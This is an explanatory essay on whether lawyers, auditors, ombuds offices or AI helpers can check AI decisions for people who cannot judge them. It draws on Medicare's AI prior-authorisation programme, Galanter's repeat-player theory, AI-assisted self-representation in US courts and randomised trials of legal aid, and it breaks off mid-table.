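# Can representative intermediaries oversee AI systems on behalf of non-expert users?

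## When the people who rely on an AI system cannot judge it

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman from Cle Elum, Washington, has scoliosis and degenerative joint disease. In February 2026 his doctor recommended an epidural steroid injection for his back pain. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, had paid for this treatment before without significant delay, but on 4 March it refused. According to a report from Senator Cantwell's office, the refusal came under WISeR, a new programme that uses artificial intelligence to screen requests for treatment.

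WISeR began in six states in January 2026 and covers a little over a dozen services that federal officials consider prone to fraud or overuse. Private technology companies run the software, and a clinician at the company must review any refusal the AI proposes, according to BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*. Edgerly knows his own back better than anyone, but neither he nor an outsider who hears his story can tell whether the software misread his file or applied a sound rule correctly.

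Many people now depend on AI outputs and decisions that they cannot check. One answer is an intermediary, meaning a person, body or system that checks an AI system for them. An intermediary could be a lawyer, an auditor, an ombudsman or another AI system. The client is the non-expert for whom the intermediary acts, whether or not that person chose the intermediary.

### Why experience, reviews and disclosure fall short

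Economists call a good or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts such goods with ones that are easier to judge. Buyers already know what petrol is, can inspect clothes before buying them, and learn a wine's quality by drinking it. They may never learn the quality of a car repair. In an example from *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a mechanic replaces a whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough. The car runs, and the owner doesn't find out that the replacement was unnecessary.

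Some AI output is easy to judge after the fact, such as code that crashes. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, could judge WISeR's delays because he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). It is harder for patients to judge whether a refusal is correct, because a patient who never gets the injection doesn't find out whether it would have helped.

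Field experiments have measured how sellers use this kind of advantage. In one that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In another, researchers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took passengers who seemed new to the city on detours about twice as long as the ones they took with locals, and the rate of overcharging rose from 6% to 22% when the passenger also seemed not to know the tariff.

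Reviews give sellers a reason to behave well, but reviewers who could not judge the service have little to report. In undercover visits to garages, customers who hinted that they might come back paid a diagnosis fee about 37% lower than customers who were leaving town, yet got just as many unnecessary or insufficient repairs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer find no systematic effect of reputation on fraud across the studies they cover. However, Erlei (2025) notes in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that online ratings improved outcomes in a later field experiment on computer repairs. Reviews probably work best for faults that at least some customers notice.

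With AI there is a further difficulty, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) expresses in a formula. A user who relies on an AI system for task x gets a payoff of

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q,

where σ²(x) is the system's mean squared error at that task and q measures how much error the user can afford. It is large when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Doing without the AI yields 0, so relying on it pays only when σ²(x) is smaller than q. The user, however, never sees σ²(x). Benchmarks and other people's anecdotes describe performance in general, and a system that does well on average can still be bad at the one question this user has. Edgerly could not act on a bad review in any case, because WISeR's rules follow the place of treatment and patients do not pick the vendor.

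Disclosure has a mixed record too. Some research suggests that requiring advisers to disclose a conflict of interest makes their advice more biased and their clients less likely to reject it. In Erlei's experiments, however, disclosure helped under particular conditions. Human consumers bought treatments from experts for a problem they could not diagnose themselves, and some experts let a language model set their prices and choose treatments. When consumers could see which objective an expert had given the model, experts who had chosen efficiency over self-interest attracted the customers, and the market worked much better. The gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. Erlei adds that outside the laboratory, some regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures credible, which implies that somebody has to check them.

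The second opinion is the closest thing to an intermediary in this literature. In laboratory markets, being able to get one reduces overtreatment, but it makes the market more efficient only when search costs are low. In the Swiss study, the patient told some dentists that he was waiting for another dentist's opinion of his X-ray, but the rate of needless recommendations was only slightly lower, at 27% rather than 29%. Liability, a rule that obliges the seller to solve the customer's problem, does better than most other remedies in the experiments. But somebody must show that the service failed, and in medicine a bad outcome does not prove bad treatment.

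### Advocates, auditors and ombuds bodies

An advocate takes the client's side in a dispute or decision. An auditor inspects a system or company against a standard and reports what it finds. An ombuds body is an impartial office that investigates complaints and can usually recommend remedies but not order them. Their different powers matter when they examine software that someone else controls.

| Intermediary | Whom it serves | What it may see | What it can compel |
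|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | The client | The client's own papers, and what a court or agency makes the other side hand over | Evidence and remedies, but only through that court or agency |
| Auditor | Whoever commissions or requires the audit; affected people only indirectly | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Usually nothing; it publishes or delivers a finding |
| Ombuds body | Neither side | Usually the records of the bodies within its remit | Usually answers, but not the remedy |

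The health insurer UnitedHealth has faced two of the three, a lawsuit and an audit. The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that the plaintiffs link to wrongful refusals of care. The case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). It has also taken three years, against a repeat player, a party that faces many similar disputes and can plan across them. The company's audit of its medical policies found minor issues in how it writes the criteria for approving care. The audit did not examine how staff or software apply those criteria, which is what a patient who has been refused care would want to know (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

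Ireland's Ombudsman for Children is a typical ombuds office. It investigates complaints made by or for children about public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals, according to its *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That list does not include private companies' chatbots. Some offices called ombudsmen have stronger powers. For example, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the police to inform people whose images they had run through Clearview AI's facial recognition software.

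Researchers who build AI systems have a related problem, because they train models partly on human judgments of the models' answers. This works only while the humans can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Most of these methods help the overseer, for example by splitting a hard question into easier parts or by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers, which is called debate. The overseer usually works for the developer and wants a system that behaves well in general, whereas Edgerly wants to know about one decision. Both must rely on a helper whose work they can only partly check.

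### Five conditions

An intermediary helps its client only if the case reaches it (reach), it sees the information it needs (access), it recognises the error (competence), it reports truthfully (loyalty), and something changes as a result (remedy).

People cannot complain about an AI system if they do not know it was involved. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) reports that Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018. Others know but do not complain. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) links to a news headline about Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. According to the headline, nobody appealed nine in ten refusals in 2024, though four in five appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are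 probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate is a poor guide to the uncontested refusals. People may also complain to an office that has no power to hear their case. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) warns that people who took wrong financial advice from an unregulated AI platform probably cannot rely on the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, where Harris is chief operating officer.

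Intermediaries often have to fight for information about these systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for records about WISeR in January 2026 and sued after receiving none by late March. It then obtained roughly 1,000 pages, which showed that two vendors had refused 5,944 requests in three months. In a dispute over cuts to disability support, Idaho claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid budgets was a trade secret.

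An intermediary that has the documents must also be able to understand them. In the *Letter of Concern* (2026), an ombudsperson wrote to colleagues that digital cases need specialist knowledge, time and resources, and proposed that the offices pool their efforts. Ireland's children's ombudsman has asked for extra money to use the powers it gains under the European Union's AI Act.

A skilled overseer may not be loyal to the people it represents. The clinician who reviews WISeR's refusals may be competent, but the clinician's employer earns money from requests it refuses, unless an appeal reverses the refusal. Medicare ties payment to quality scores as a safeguard, but low scores cut the payment by only 5 to 10%, according to records EFF obtained. Economists and political scientists use the term "capture" when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, but here the contract creates the conflict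 of interest from the start.

Even after a challenge succeeds, the remedy can take years. The people who challenged Idaho's formula argued that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace it. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) report in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that the state had still not fully replaced the formula in 2026.

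### A worked chain

The effects of the conditions multiply. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a faulty AI system harms 1,000 people and an intermediary is available to all of them.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms them | | 1,000 |
| They complain | 10% | 100 |
| The intermediary takes the case | 50% | 50 |
| It recognises the error | 80% | 40 |
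| The client gets a remedy | 50% | 20 |

Although no single step looks disastrous and the intermediary is right 80% of the time, 980 people get nothing. That 80% already accounts for the intermediary's access, competence and loyalty, and raising it to 100% would help only five more people. Doubling the share who complain would help twenty more, provided the intermediary could handle the extra cases at the same rate. Even if every later step worked perfectly, the number of people helped could not exceed the 100 who complained.

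An intermediary may take on fewer than half of the complaints it receives. The European Ombudsman (2026) reported handling 3,490 complaints in 2025 and counted 492 inquiries, or about one inquiry for every seven complaints. This ratio is only a rough measure of how often a deserving case gets a hearing, because many complaints to such an office fall outside its remit.

Suppose that one of the 40 recognised errors leads the operator to correct the faulty rule and reopen every decision made under it. This is a systemic remedy, a change to the system or rule that helps everyone affected, not only the person who complained. All 1,000 people benefit, including the 900 who did not complain. Even a 2% chance of such a remedy would help 20 people on average, as many as handling the cases individually. If the operator corrected the rule without reopening past decisions, the change would protect the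 next 1,000 people but would not help the first 1,000.

That requires someone to notice that the 40 errors are the same error. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a municipal decision system in which complaints went to the caseworker responsible for each file and nobody tracked error metrics. The paper raised the possibility that staff would settle complaints one at a time, so the developers would never hear of a pattern or fix it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), individual grievance procedures are worst at handling harms that are small for each person but large in total.

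Pi, Lichner and colleagues examined 43 cases in which people contested an AI system. Some institutions paid or reinstated individuals while resisting any wider change. Character.AI, a chatbot company, instead made a wider change first, restricting minors' access to its chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. The sample leans towards disputes that drew press or court attention, so it shows which outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

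### Redress as a policy proposal

Pi and Proctor argue that AI governance has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens to people afterwards. They divide redress into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to complain, gathering evidence, and responding to the decision. They take the idea of an AI ombudsman from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The ombudsman would help people choose where to complain and would also tell governments which harms people report. For harms spread over many people, they favour representative actions, in which a qualified organisation sues on behalf of a group. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) raise a similar concern in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI*. They consider private law's usual model, in which one claimant seeks a sum of money, too narrow for new technologies.

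Politicians and policy groups in different countries have proposed AI ombudsmen. The Canadian Science Policy Centre has published a proposal for an AI Ombudsperson Office with a national platform for reporting incidents. In Russia, Boris Chernyshov, the deputy speaker of the lower house, proposed in March 2026 a commissioner who would hear complaints about AI decisions and analyse algorithmic errors (www1.ru, 2026). The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends judging responsible AI by whether people can challenge decisions and obtain a remedy.

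The EU's AI Act includes a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. But in February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In March 2026, *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier) warned that proposed amendments would weaken the Act's safeguards. In the United States, *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reviewed state policy documents on AI and found that they describe harms and vulnerable groups in some detail but are vaguer about who must route a complaint or correct an error. None of the instruments in force gave affected people an AI-specific right to learn that AI had played a part in a decision, to challenge that part, or to have an AI-related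 error corrected.

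## Why frequent litigants beat occasional ones

A right to challenge AI decisions helps people only if they can use it against opponents who go to court far more often than they do. In the classic account of why this is hard, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), law professor Marc Galanter argued that much of the advantage in litigation comes from doing it repeatedly, and he expected new rules alone to change little.

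Galanter's ideal repeat player faces many similar disputes and has little at stake in any one of them, so it can put its long-run interests first. Insurers, prosecutors and finance companies come close to this ideal. A one-shotter's claim is either too large for that person to risk losing, like an accident victim's, or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing, like a shopper's complaint about short weight. Someone whom software accuses of fraud has too much at stake to risk losing, and someone whom it refuses a cheap treatment has too little at stake to justify the cost of a challenge.

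Galanter saw repeat players and one-shotters as the ends of a scale, and he did not equate them with rich and poor. A man arrested for drunkenness every month knows the court well but lacks the means to use that knowledge, while a wealthy criminal defendant may be a one-shotter. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) stresses that Galanter never claimed the wealthy always win.

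### Nine advantages

A company that has been through earlier disputes has its first advantage before a new one begins, because it writes the standard contract, asks for the deposit and keeps the records it will need. Grossman and colleagues point out that the contract now often requires disputes to go to private arbitration, under procedures the company has picked. The company also has specialists who can reuse their work, so each new case costs it little to start, and it knows the officials. Galanter cites a study of a court where creditors went to seize debtors' wages. The clerk scheduled hearings to suit the heaviest users, and seemed more willing to believe a creditor he knew than a debtor he had never met.

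In bargaining, a repeat player can credibly threaten to fight, because giving in once would invite more claims. One-shotters have no bargaining reputation to protect, but they can fight without fear of reprisal in the next dispute.

Repeat players can also take more risk in any one case. Suppose an accident victim has an even chance of winning $200,000. The claim is worth $100,000 on average, but a victim who cannot afford to leave with nothing may accept $60,000. An insurer with thousands of such claims cares only about its average payout, so each such settlement saves it $40,000.

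The other four advantages concern the rules themselves. Repeat players can lobby for favourable rules, and they can also obtain them from courts by settling cases likely to set a bad precedent and fighting those likely to set a good one. In disputes with their dealers, American car manufacturers could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases, while the dealers mostly wanted the money. Galanter expected this to shift precedent in favour of repeat players over time.

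Frequent litigants also learn from experience which rules will matter in practice and which will stay on paper, and they can afford to make sure the ones that help them take effect. Tenants in Detroit gained new legal defences against eviction but raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords still got everything they asked for in 97%.

Courts add to these advantages because they rely on the parties to bring claims and evidence, and they have more cases than they can hear properly. He and Su (2013), in *Do the “Haves” Come Out Ahead in Shanghai Courts?*, describe overload as the main flaw that, in Galanter's account, lets cases be decided by resources rather than merits. Delay usually favors whoever already holds the money, such as an insurer that has refused to pay a claim and keeps its cash while the case waits.

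### What a rule is worth

A firm and its users value a precedent very differently. Suppose the firm's software will produce 10,000 disputes of $500, each with a different user, and a court is about to decide a point that would shift the win rate in all of them by ten percentage points.

| Party | Calculation | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 10% × 10,000 × $500 | $500,000 |
| One user | 10% × 1 × $500 | $50 |
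| A body representing 2,000 users | 10% × 2,000 × $500 | $100,000 |

If it costs $20,000 to argue the point properly, the firm and the representative body will both pay, but the single user won't, even with the original $500 claim also at stake. The firm also has the cheaper option of offering a user with a strong case $5,000, ten times the claim. Any sensible user would accept, and the court would never rule on the point.

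The body is still the weaker party, since the firm can justify spending five times as much. Users also have little reason to join, because if the body wins, four-fifths of the benefit goes to the 8,000 who are not members. Galanter draws here on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that large groups have trouble organising unless they can compel people to contribute or offer members something extra.

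A favourable rule may also be worth less to users than the table suggests. The firm would invoke a rule in its favour in every dispute. If users invoked theirs in only 3% of disputes, like the Detroit tenants, its total value to all 10,000 users would fall from $500,000 to $15,000.

### Whom the lawyer depends on

Galanter accepted that people with lawyers do better, a claim that later researchers tested in randomised trials. But he doubted that lawyers make the parties equal, even though lawyers are repeat players themselves. Companies buy more legal work, buy it steadily and monitor it more closely. Lawyers who serve individuals often see each client only once. Galanter wrote that such a lawyer's permanent client is "the forum, the opposite party, or the intermediary who supplies clients".

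A criminal defence lawyer, for example, will still need the goodwill of the same prosecutors and court staff after a client's case ends. Financial incentives have the same effect. One study he cites found that lawyers lost money on all but the largest injury claims if they prepared thoroughly and did not settle early. He also thought that lawyers had an interest in keeping the law complicated and would favour reforms that helped their clients without making lawyers unnecessary.

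A lawyer's loyalty to each client can make a systemic remedy harder to win. A company can give up one case to protect the rest, but professional ethics forbids a lawyer for individuals from sacrificing one client for the others. In the example, a lawyer who acted for all 2,000 users could not press one of them to turn down a $5,000 settlement, even though accepting it might deprive the others of a rule worth nearly $100,000.

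### Organising the one-shotters

Galanter thought that reformers had plenty of rules but lacked parties able to pursue long-range strategies. His main remedy was to create such parties by organising one-shotters into repeat players. Trade unions and tenants' unions do this by bargaining for their members. ASCAP, an American society that manages performing rights, pursues royalties too small for individual composers to pursue themselves. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, chose clients whose cases would advance its legal aims, which made it the repeat player in its fight against racial restrictions on house sales. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, raises the stakes until the defendant can no longer accept the risk of losing one case for better results across many.

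Frequent litigants can also change an agency's practice by bringing many cases. A lawyer at Mobilization for Youth, an anti-poverty organisation, explained that the welfare department could buy out a single case to avoid a ruling, but that if his office gave it a thousand cases to buy out, the department's practice changed even though the written law did not.

Some groups are hard to organise because their members have no lasting interest on either side, such as people who buy a house and later sell one. Members of an organisation can also become one-shotters in disputes with it, as some workers have with their unions. Galanter had little faith in public agencies that press claims for individuals, because they tend to wait for complaints and then treat each one as a separate grievance. The municipal decision system described earlier has the same weakness, since complaints went to individual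 caseworkers.

### How the theory has fared

*The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (Epp, 1999) summarizes Galanter's argument that parties with more resources will generally do better because they are more likely to be repeat players. Researchers have found a good deal of support for the prediction that these parties do better, but much less for his explanation of why.

Most of the tests that Grossman and colleagues collected in 1999 used court records. Songer and colleagues found that, in US federal appeals court decisions from 1925 to 1988, the federal government won 51.3% of the appeals it brought, state and local governments 45.5%, businesses 30.8% and individuals 26.1%. Frequent litigants had a larger advantage when they brought the appeal than when they defended one. Songer and colleagues took this as a sign of strategy, since only the party that appeals can choose the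 case.

*A Classic at 25* (Lempert, 1999) questions whether the repeat-player theory explains governments' success in court. Government lawyers have too many cases to appeal them all, so they may drop the weak ones without any plan to shape the law. Judges may also share the government's view of the public interest. Businesses, which the theory also counts as repeat players, did less than five points better than individuals. Farole found similar success rates for governments in five state supreme courts and suspected that governments are a special kind of litigant.

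Albiston's study of disputes over family and medical leave described how employers could shape the law even while losing most cases. They won some early rulings without a trial and controlled which of these went to appeal, so the published decisions tended to favor them. Lempert accepted that this could happen, but Albiston's data did not show whether the employers were repeat players, or whether the precedents made later claims harder to win.

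Other results go against the theory. Hendley and colleagues measured how often Russian companies actually litigated, whereas most researchers had assumed it from the type of party. They found no consistent effect of repeat play, although using lawyers did matter. However, they studied how companies managed disputes, not who won in court. In Israel, Dotan compared stronger and weaker parties who took public bodies to the High Court. The differences were small, and they disappeared when the weaker parties had lawyers. This is encouraging for representation, but it does not test Galanter's theory directly, because the stronger and weaker parties were not suing each other.

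*'To Have and Have Not'* (Khan, 2015) uses unusually direct evidence from early civil district courts, including each litigant's wealth, occupation and number of lawsuits filed over a long period. Repeat players tended to be wealthier, but outcomes were independent of wealth and depended more on the type of case. Much of the courts' work was enforcing debts, and the merits of those cases may have been clear enough that skill or money made little difference.

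Which cases plaintiffs choose to bring may also explain part of the pattern. Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, analysed more than 200,000 federal civil cases and found that individual plaintiffs go to trial more often than other plaintiffs and win less often. They attribute this to differences in who decides to sue. If individuals vary more than companies in how willing they are to sue, more of them will bring weak cases and lose more often, even against opponents with no special advantage.

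Win rates are a poor measure of repeat players' advantage. Businesses win most of the debt claims they bring in small claims courts, but they often collect little of the money. When Vidmar counted a case as a win only if the business secured at least half of what it had asked for, the advantage disappeared. Win rates will also overstate repeat players' strength if, as Galanter argued, they settle the cases they expect to lose, because those cases never reach judgment.

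Lempert guessed that the "haves" do come out ahead in court, but mainly because of their wealth and power. He also thought Galanter had underrated how much a specialist lawyer can give an individual the advantages of experience. If Lempert is right, an intermediary for people affected by AI needs a substantial budget as well as experience.

### Whether cheap AI help narrows the gap

AI could make up for some of what one-shotters lack, because it makes legal knowledge and drafting cheap. In the example above, suppose a user has an even chance of winning the $500. The claim is worth bringing if it costs $20, but not if it costs $1,000. But cheaper drafting does not raise the user's stake in later cases, so the rule is still worth only $50 to them, and they will still take the $5,000.

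Even the savings may not last. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as a dispute resolved in their favour. In litigation, the result often depends less on how good one side's work is than on whether it is better than the other side's. If both sides adopt AI, each may have to produce more to get the same result.

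The precedent Curl and colleagues cite is discovery, the stage at which American litigants must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but the number of documents grew enormously, and each side could raise the other's costs by requesting or handing over too many. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties handed over more than a thousand pages for every page that reached a trial. Curl and colleagues concede that there is little good evidence on whether digitisation itself raised costs.

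*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on what has happened to people who represent themselves since chatbots arrived. It analyses more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding prisoners' cases, and compares self-represented people before and after chatbots arrived. The docket entries in the table are the filings, orders and other events that a court records in a case. The outcomes cover only self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

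| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented share of new cases | About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Self-represented cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, other cases | 18.2 | 22.5 (mid-2025) |
| Outcome: dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
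| Outcome: settled | 20% | 23% |
| Outcome: clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Outcome: clear win | Under 1% | Under 1% |

More people are getting into court, but their chances of winning look much the same. Activity has risen in cases with and without lawyers, as expected under the arms-race argument, although the totals include the court's own orders as well as both parties' filings. Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it was "sort of unclear" whether people were getting more justice in substance.

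The figures can also be read more hopefully, because with similar odds and twice as many cases, more people get something. Settlements among these quickly resolved cases rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Nobody knows what those settlements were worth, and the 180-day limit leaves out slower cases, including most that would reach a trial. On the other hand, *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely than others to be dismissed, and ended at earlier stages. People who rely on AI may have had weaker cases to begin with, so this does not prove that the drafting hurt them.

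AI may also not have caused the surge. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* attributes the surge to economic hardship and, in 2025, the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law. Hardship is a poor explanation because people who fall behind on their debts usually end up as defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled. *The New Pro Se* (2026) likewise found that the surge did not closely track financial hardship. The retreat from enforcement may explain part of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in 2024.

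Georgetown Law also doubts the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI-written text. The software flagged 18% of sampled complaints in early 2026, from people with and without lawyers, but only one of 800 from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms probably don't explain the rise. Shah and Levy say the pattern of filings is hard to explain without AI, but they don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase.

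A rise in filings could eventually hurt the people filing if it slows the courts and the delay favours whoever holds the money. At the end of 2025, however, self-represented cases were still closing about as fast as before the pandemic.

AI seems most likely to narrow the gap where one side currently does nothing. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of people sued over debts in the United States lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding is not complicated. A basic answer could change the result in many of these cases, even when the collector's paperwork is polished. Debt collectors have used technology to file cheaply for years, so defendants are the side that needs to catch up.

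## Randomised trials of giving people a lawyer

People with lawyers do better in court than people without them, but selection effects, rather than the lawyers, may be the reason. Lawyers turn down weak cases, and someone organised enough to find a lawyer may also be good at arguing their own case. Judges who can appoint lawyers may do so with the likely outcome in mind.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between people with lawyers and people without. Suppose 200 tenants face eviction. Half have strong cases and keep their homes 80% of the time, and half have weak cases and keep them 20% of the time, with or without a lawyer. If lawyers take 70 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, their clients keep their homes in 58 of 80 cases, or 73%. The other tenants keep theirs in 42 of 120, or 35%. Selection can also make lawyers look less helpful than they are, because people in the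 worst trouble may try hardest to get one.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of American studies that compared people with and without lawyers in civil cases. They trusted only two, both randomised, and thought one other might be sound. Legal aid offices can run randomised trials because they usually have more applicants than they can help. If an office draws lots to decide who is offered help, those who get an offer and those who don't differ only by chance.

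### Offering a lawyer and having one

An office can randomly assign offers of representation but not representation itself, because some people never follow up an offer and some of those turned away find help elsewhere. Many readers of Greiner and Pattanayak's drafts objected, "with startling force", that only actual representation mattered. Greiner and Pattanayak replied that the offer is what an office controls. If only 3% of the people it approached ended up with a lawyer, the programme would not be a success, even if those few got excellent results. Dropping the people who did not follow up would also reintroduce selection bias, since they probably differ from those who did.

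Researchers can still estimate what having a lawyer does, by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference the offer made to representation:

effect of having a lawyer = effect of the offer / (share represented with an offer − share represented without one)

If offering people a lawyer raises the win rate by 10 percentage points and the share who have a lawyer by 50 points, then having a lawyer raises the win rate by 20 points. This assumes that the offer helps only by getting people a lawyer, and the 20-point estimate applies only to people who have a lawyer because of the offer.

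### Tenants in Manhattan

In the early 1990s, by one estimate, 98% of landlords in New York City's Housing Court had lawyers, compared with 12% of tenants. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial of giving more tenants lawyers. A paralegal approached poor tenants waiting in line to answer claims for unpaid rent, and a legal aid lawyer checked that each faced eviction and stood to benefit from help. A research assistant then handed the lawyer a numbered envelope containing the tenant's group assignment. Each group had 134 tenants, and the same three judges heard both groups' cases without knowing who was in the study.

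Only 56% of the tenants assigned a lawyer got one, and 4% of the other group found one on their own. The staff had planned to sort tenants by whether they needed a lawyer, a paralegal or only advice. They dropped the plan because they could not tell which cases required a lawyer, but by then they had handled some cases inconsistently.

Even so, the court entered judgments against about 32% of the tenants assigned a lawyer, compared with 52% of the others. Fewer of those assigned a lawyer failed to appear (16% against 28%), and more of them obtained agreements that required repairs or a rent reduction. By the formula above, having a lawyer cut the risk of a judgment by about 38 percentage points (20/(0.56 − 0.04)). The article's headline figures, 22% for tenants with lawyers and 51% for those without, show a gap of 29 points, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

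The legal aid lawyers told Seron and colleagues that much of their work was finding out how much rent the tenant really owed and negotiating time to pay. They also chased the welfare agency when it had paid too little or paid the wrong landlord, and won rent reductions when landlords had not made repairs on time. Cases took longer, at 111 days rather than 82, but fewer came back to court after judgment. The records do not show how many tenants actually had to leave, or whether landlords made the repairs.

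Seron and colleagues wondered whether the trial's results would hold if every eligible tenant had a lawyer. New York has since begun offering free lawyers in housing court to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. The programme reached some ZIP codes before others, and the Furman Center's *Do Lawyers Matter?* (2021) compares them. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court*, a later analysis of court data from 2016 to 2019, makes the same kind of comparison. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose the legal right to their homes or face an eviction warrant, and the court ordered them to pay less. These results agree with the trial's at a much larger scale, but they depend on neighbourhoods that got lawyers early being otherwise comparable to the rest. Court records also don't show whether landlords responded by raising rents or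 choosing tenants more carefully.

### Unemployment claimants in Massachusetts

Greiner and Pattanayak ran their own trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients under supervision. In Massachusetts, workers who lose their jobs can appeal if the state refuses them unemployment benefits, and former employers can appeal if the state grants them. Either appeal leads to a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge. Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 207 claimants who had asked the Bureau for help to two groups. The Bureau offered to represent the 78 claimants in one group and gave the 129 in the other the names of other legal services.

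About 76% of the claimants with an offer won, compared with 72% of those without. To see whether luck could explain the gap, Greiner and Pattanayak assumed that the offer had changed nobody's result and had a computer redraw the lots 500,000 times. About half of the draws produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Their preferred estimate puts the effect of the offer somewhere between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 9. With fewer statistical assumptions, the gain could be as large as 16 points. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a gain of 5 points, which a legal aid office might well care about.

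The offer slowed cases down. With an offer, cases took 53 days from the first interview to the decision, compared with 37 days without one, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*. The lawyers probably needed the time to investigate and prepare. But the state had wrongly refused benefits to about a third of the Bureau's clients and would later reverse those refusals, so the delay probably made these clients wait longer for money they were owed.

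It is less clear whether having a representative helped, because 39% of the claimants without an offer found a representative elsewhere, while 90% of those with an offer had one. The offer therefore raised representation by only 51 percentage points. Dividing the wider range by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of representation between a 12-point loss and a 31-point gain. Greiner and Pattanayak drew no firm conclusion.

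### Full and limited help against eviction

Two trials in Massachusetts examined how much worse off tenants and former homeowners facing eviction were when they got some legal help instead of a lawyer who handled the whole case. This difference matters if AI makes basic legal help cheap.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a trial in a District Court, which hears many kinds of dispute. A staff lawyer helped almost everyone in the trial with the written answer to the eviction claim and with the forms that request evidence from the other side. The researchers then randomly chose who would be offered full representation. About two-thirds of the people offered it kept their homes, compared with one-third of those with limited help. Counting payments and cancelled rent, people offered full representation were better off by an average of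 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

The companion trial, reported in Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy's *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), took place mostly in a specialised Housing Court. Everyone first either attended a class on eviction procedure, which included help with the forms, or met a staff lawyer. The legal aid office then offered full representation to 85 people and referred 99 to a "lawyer for the day", who negotiated for them in the hallway and in mediation on the day of a hearing but did not argue in court or file motions. People offered full representation received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1.7 hours for the others. The researchers found no significant difference in who kept their homes, the financial results or the burden on the court, although a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect.

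If both kinds of help worked equally well there, the lawyer time needed to fully represent 100 people could have served about 730 equally well with limited help. In the District Court, however, switching 100 people from full to limited help would have led to about 33 more of them losing their homes. Neither trial had a group that got no help, so neither can show whether limited help is better than nothing.

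### Why the results differ

| Setting | How clients reached the lawyers | Help for the comparison group | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
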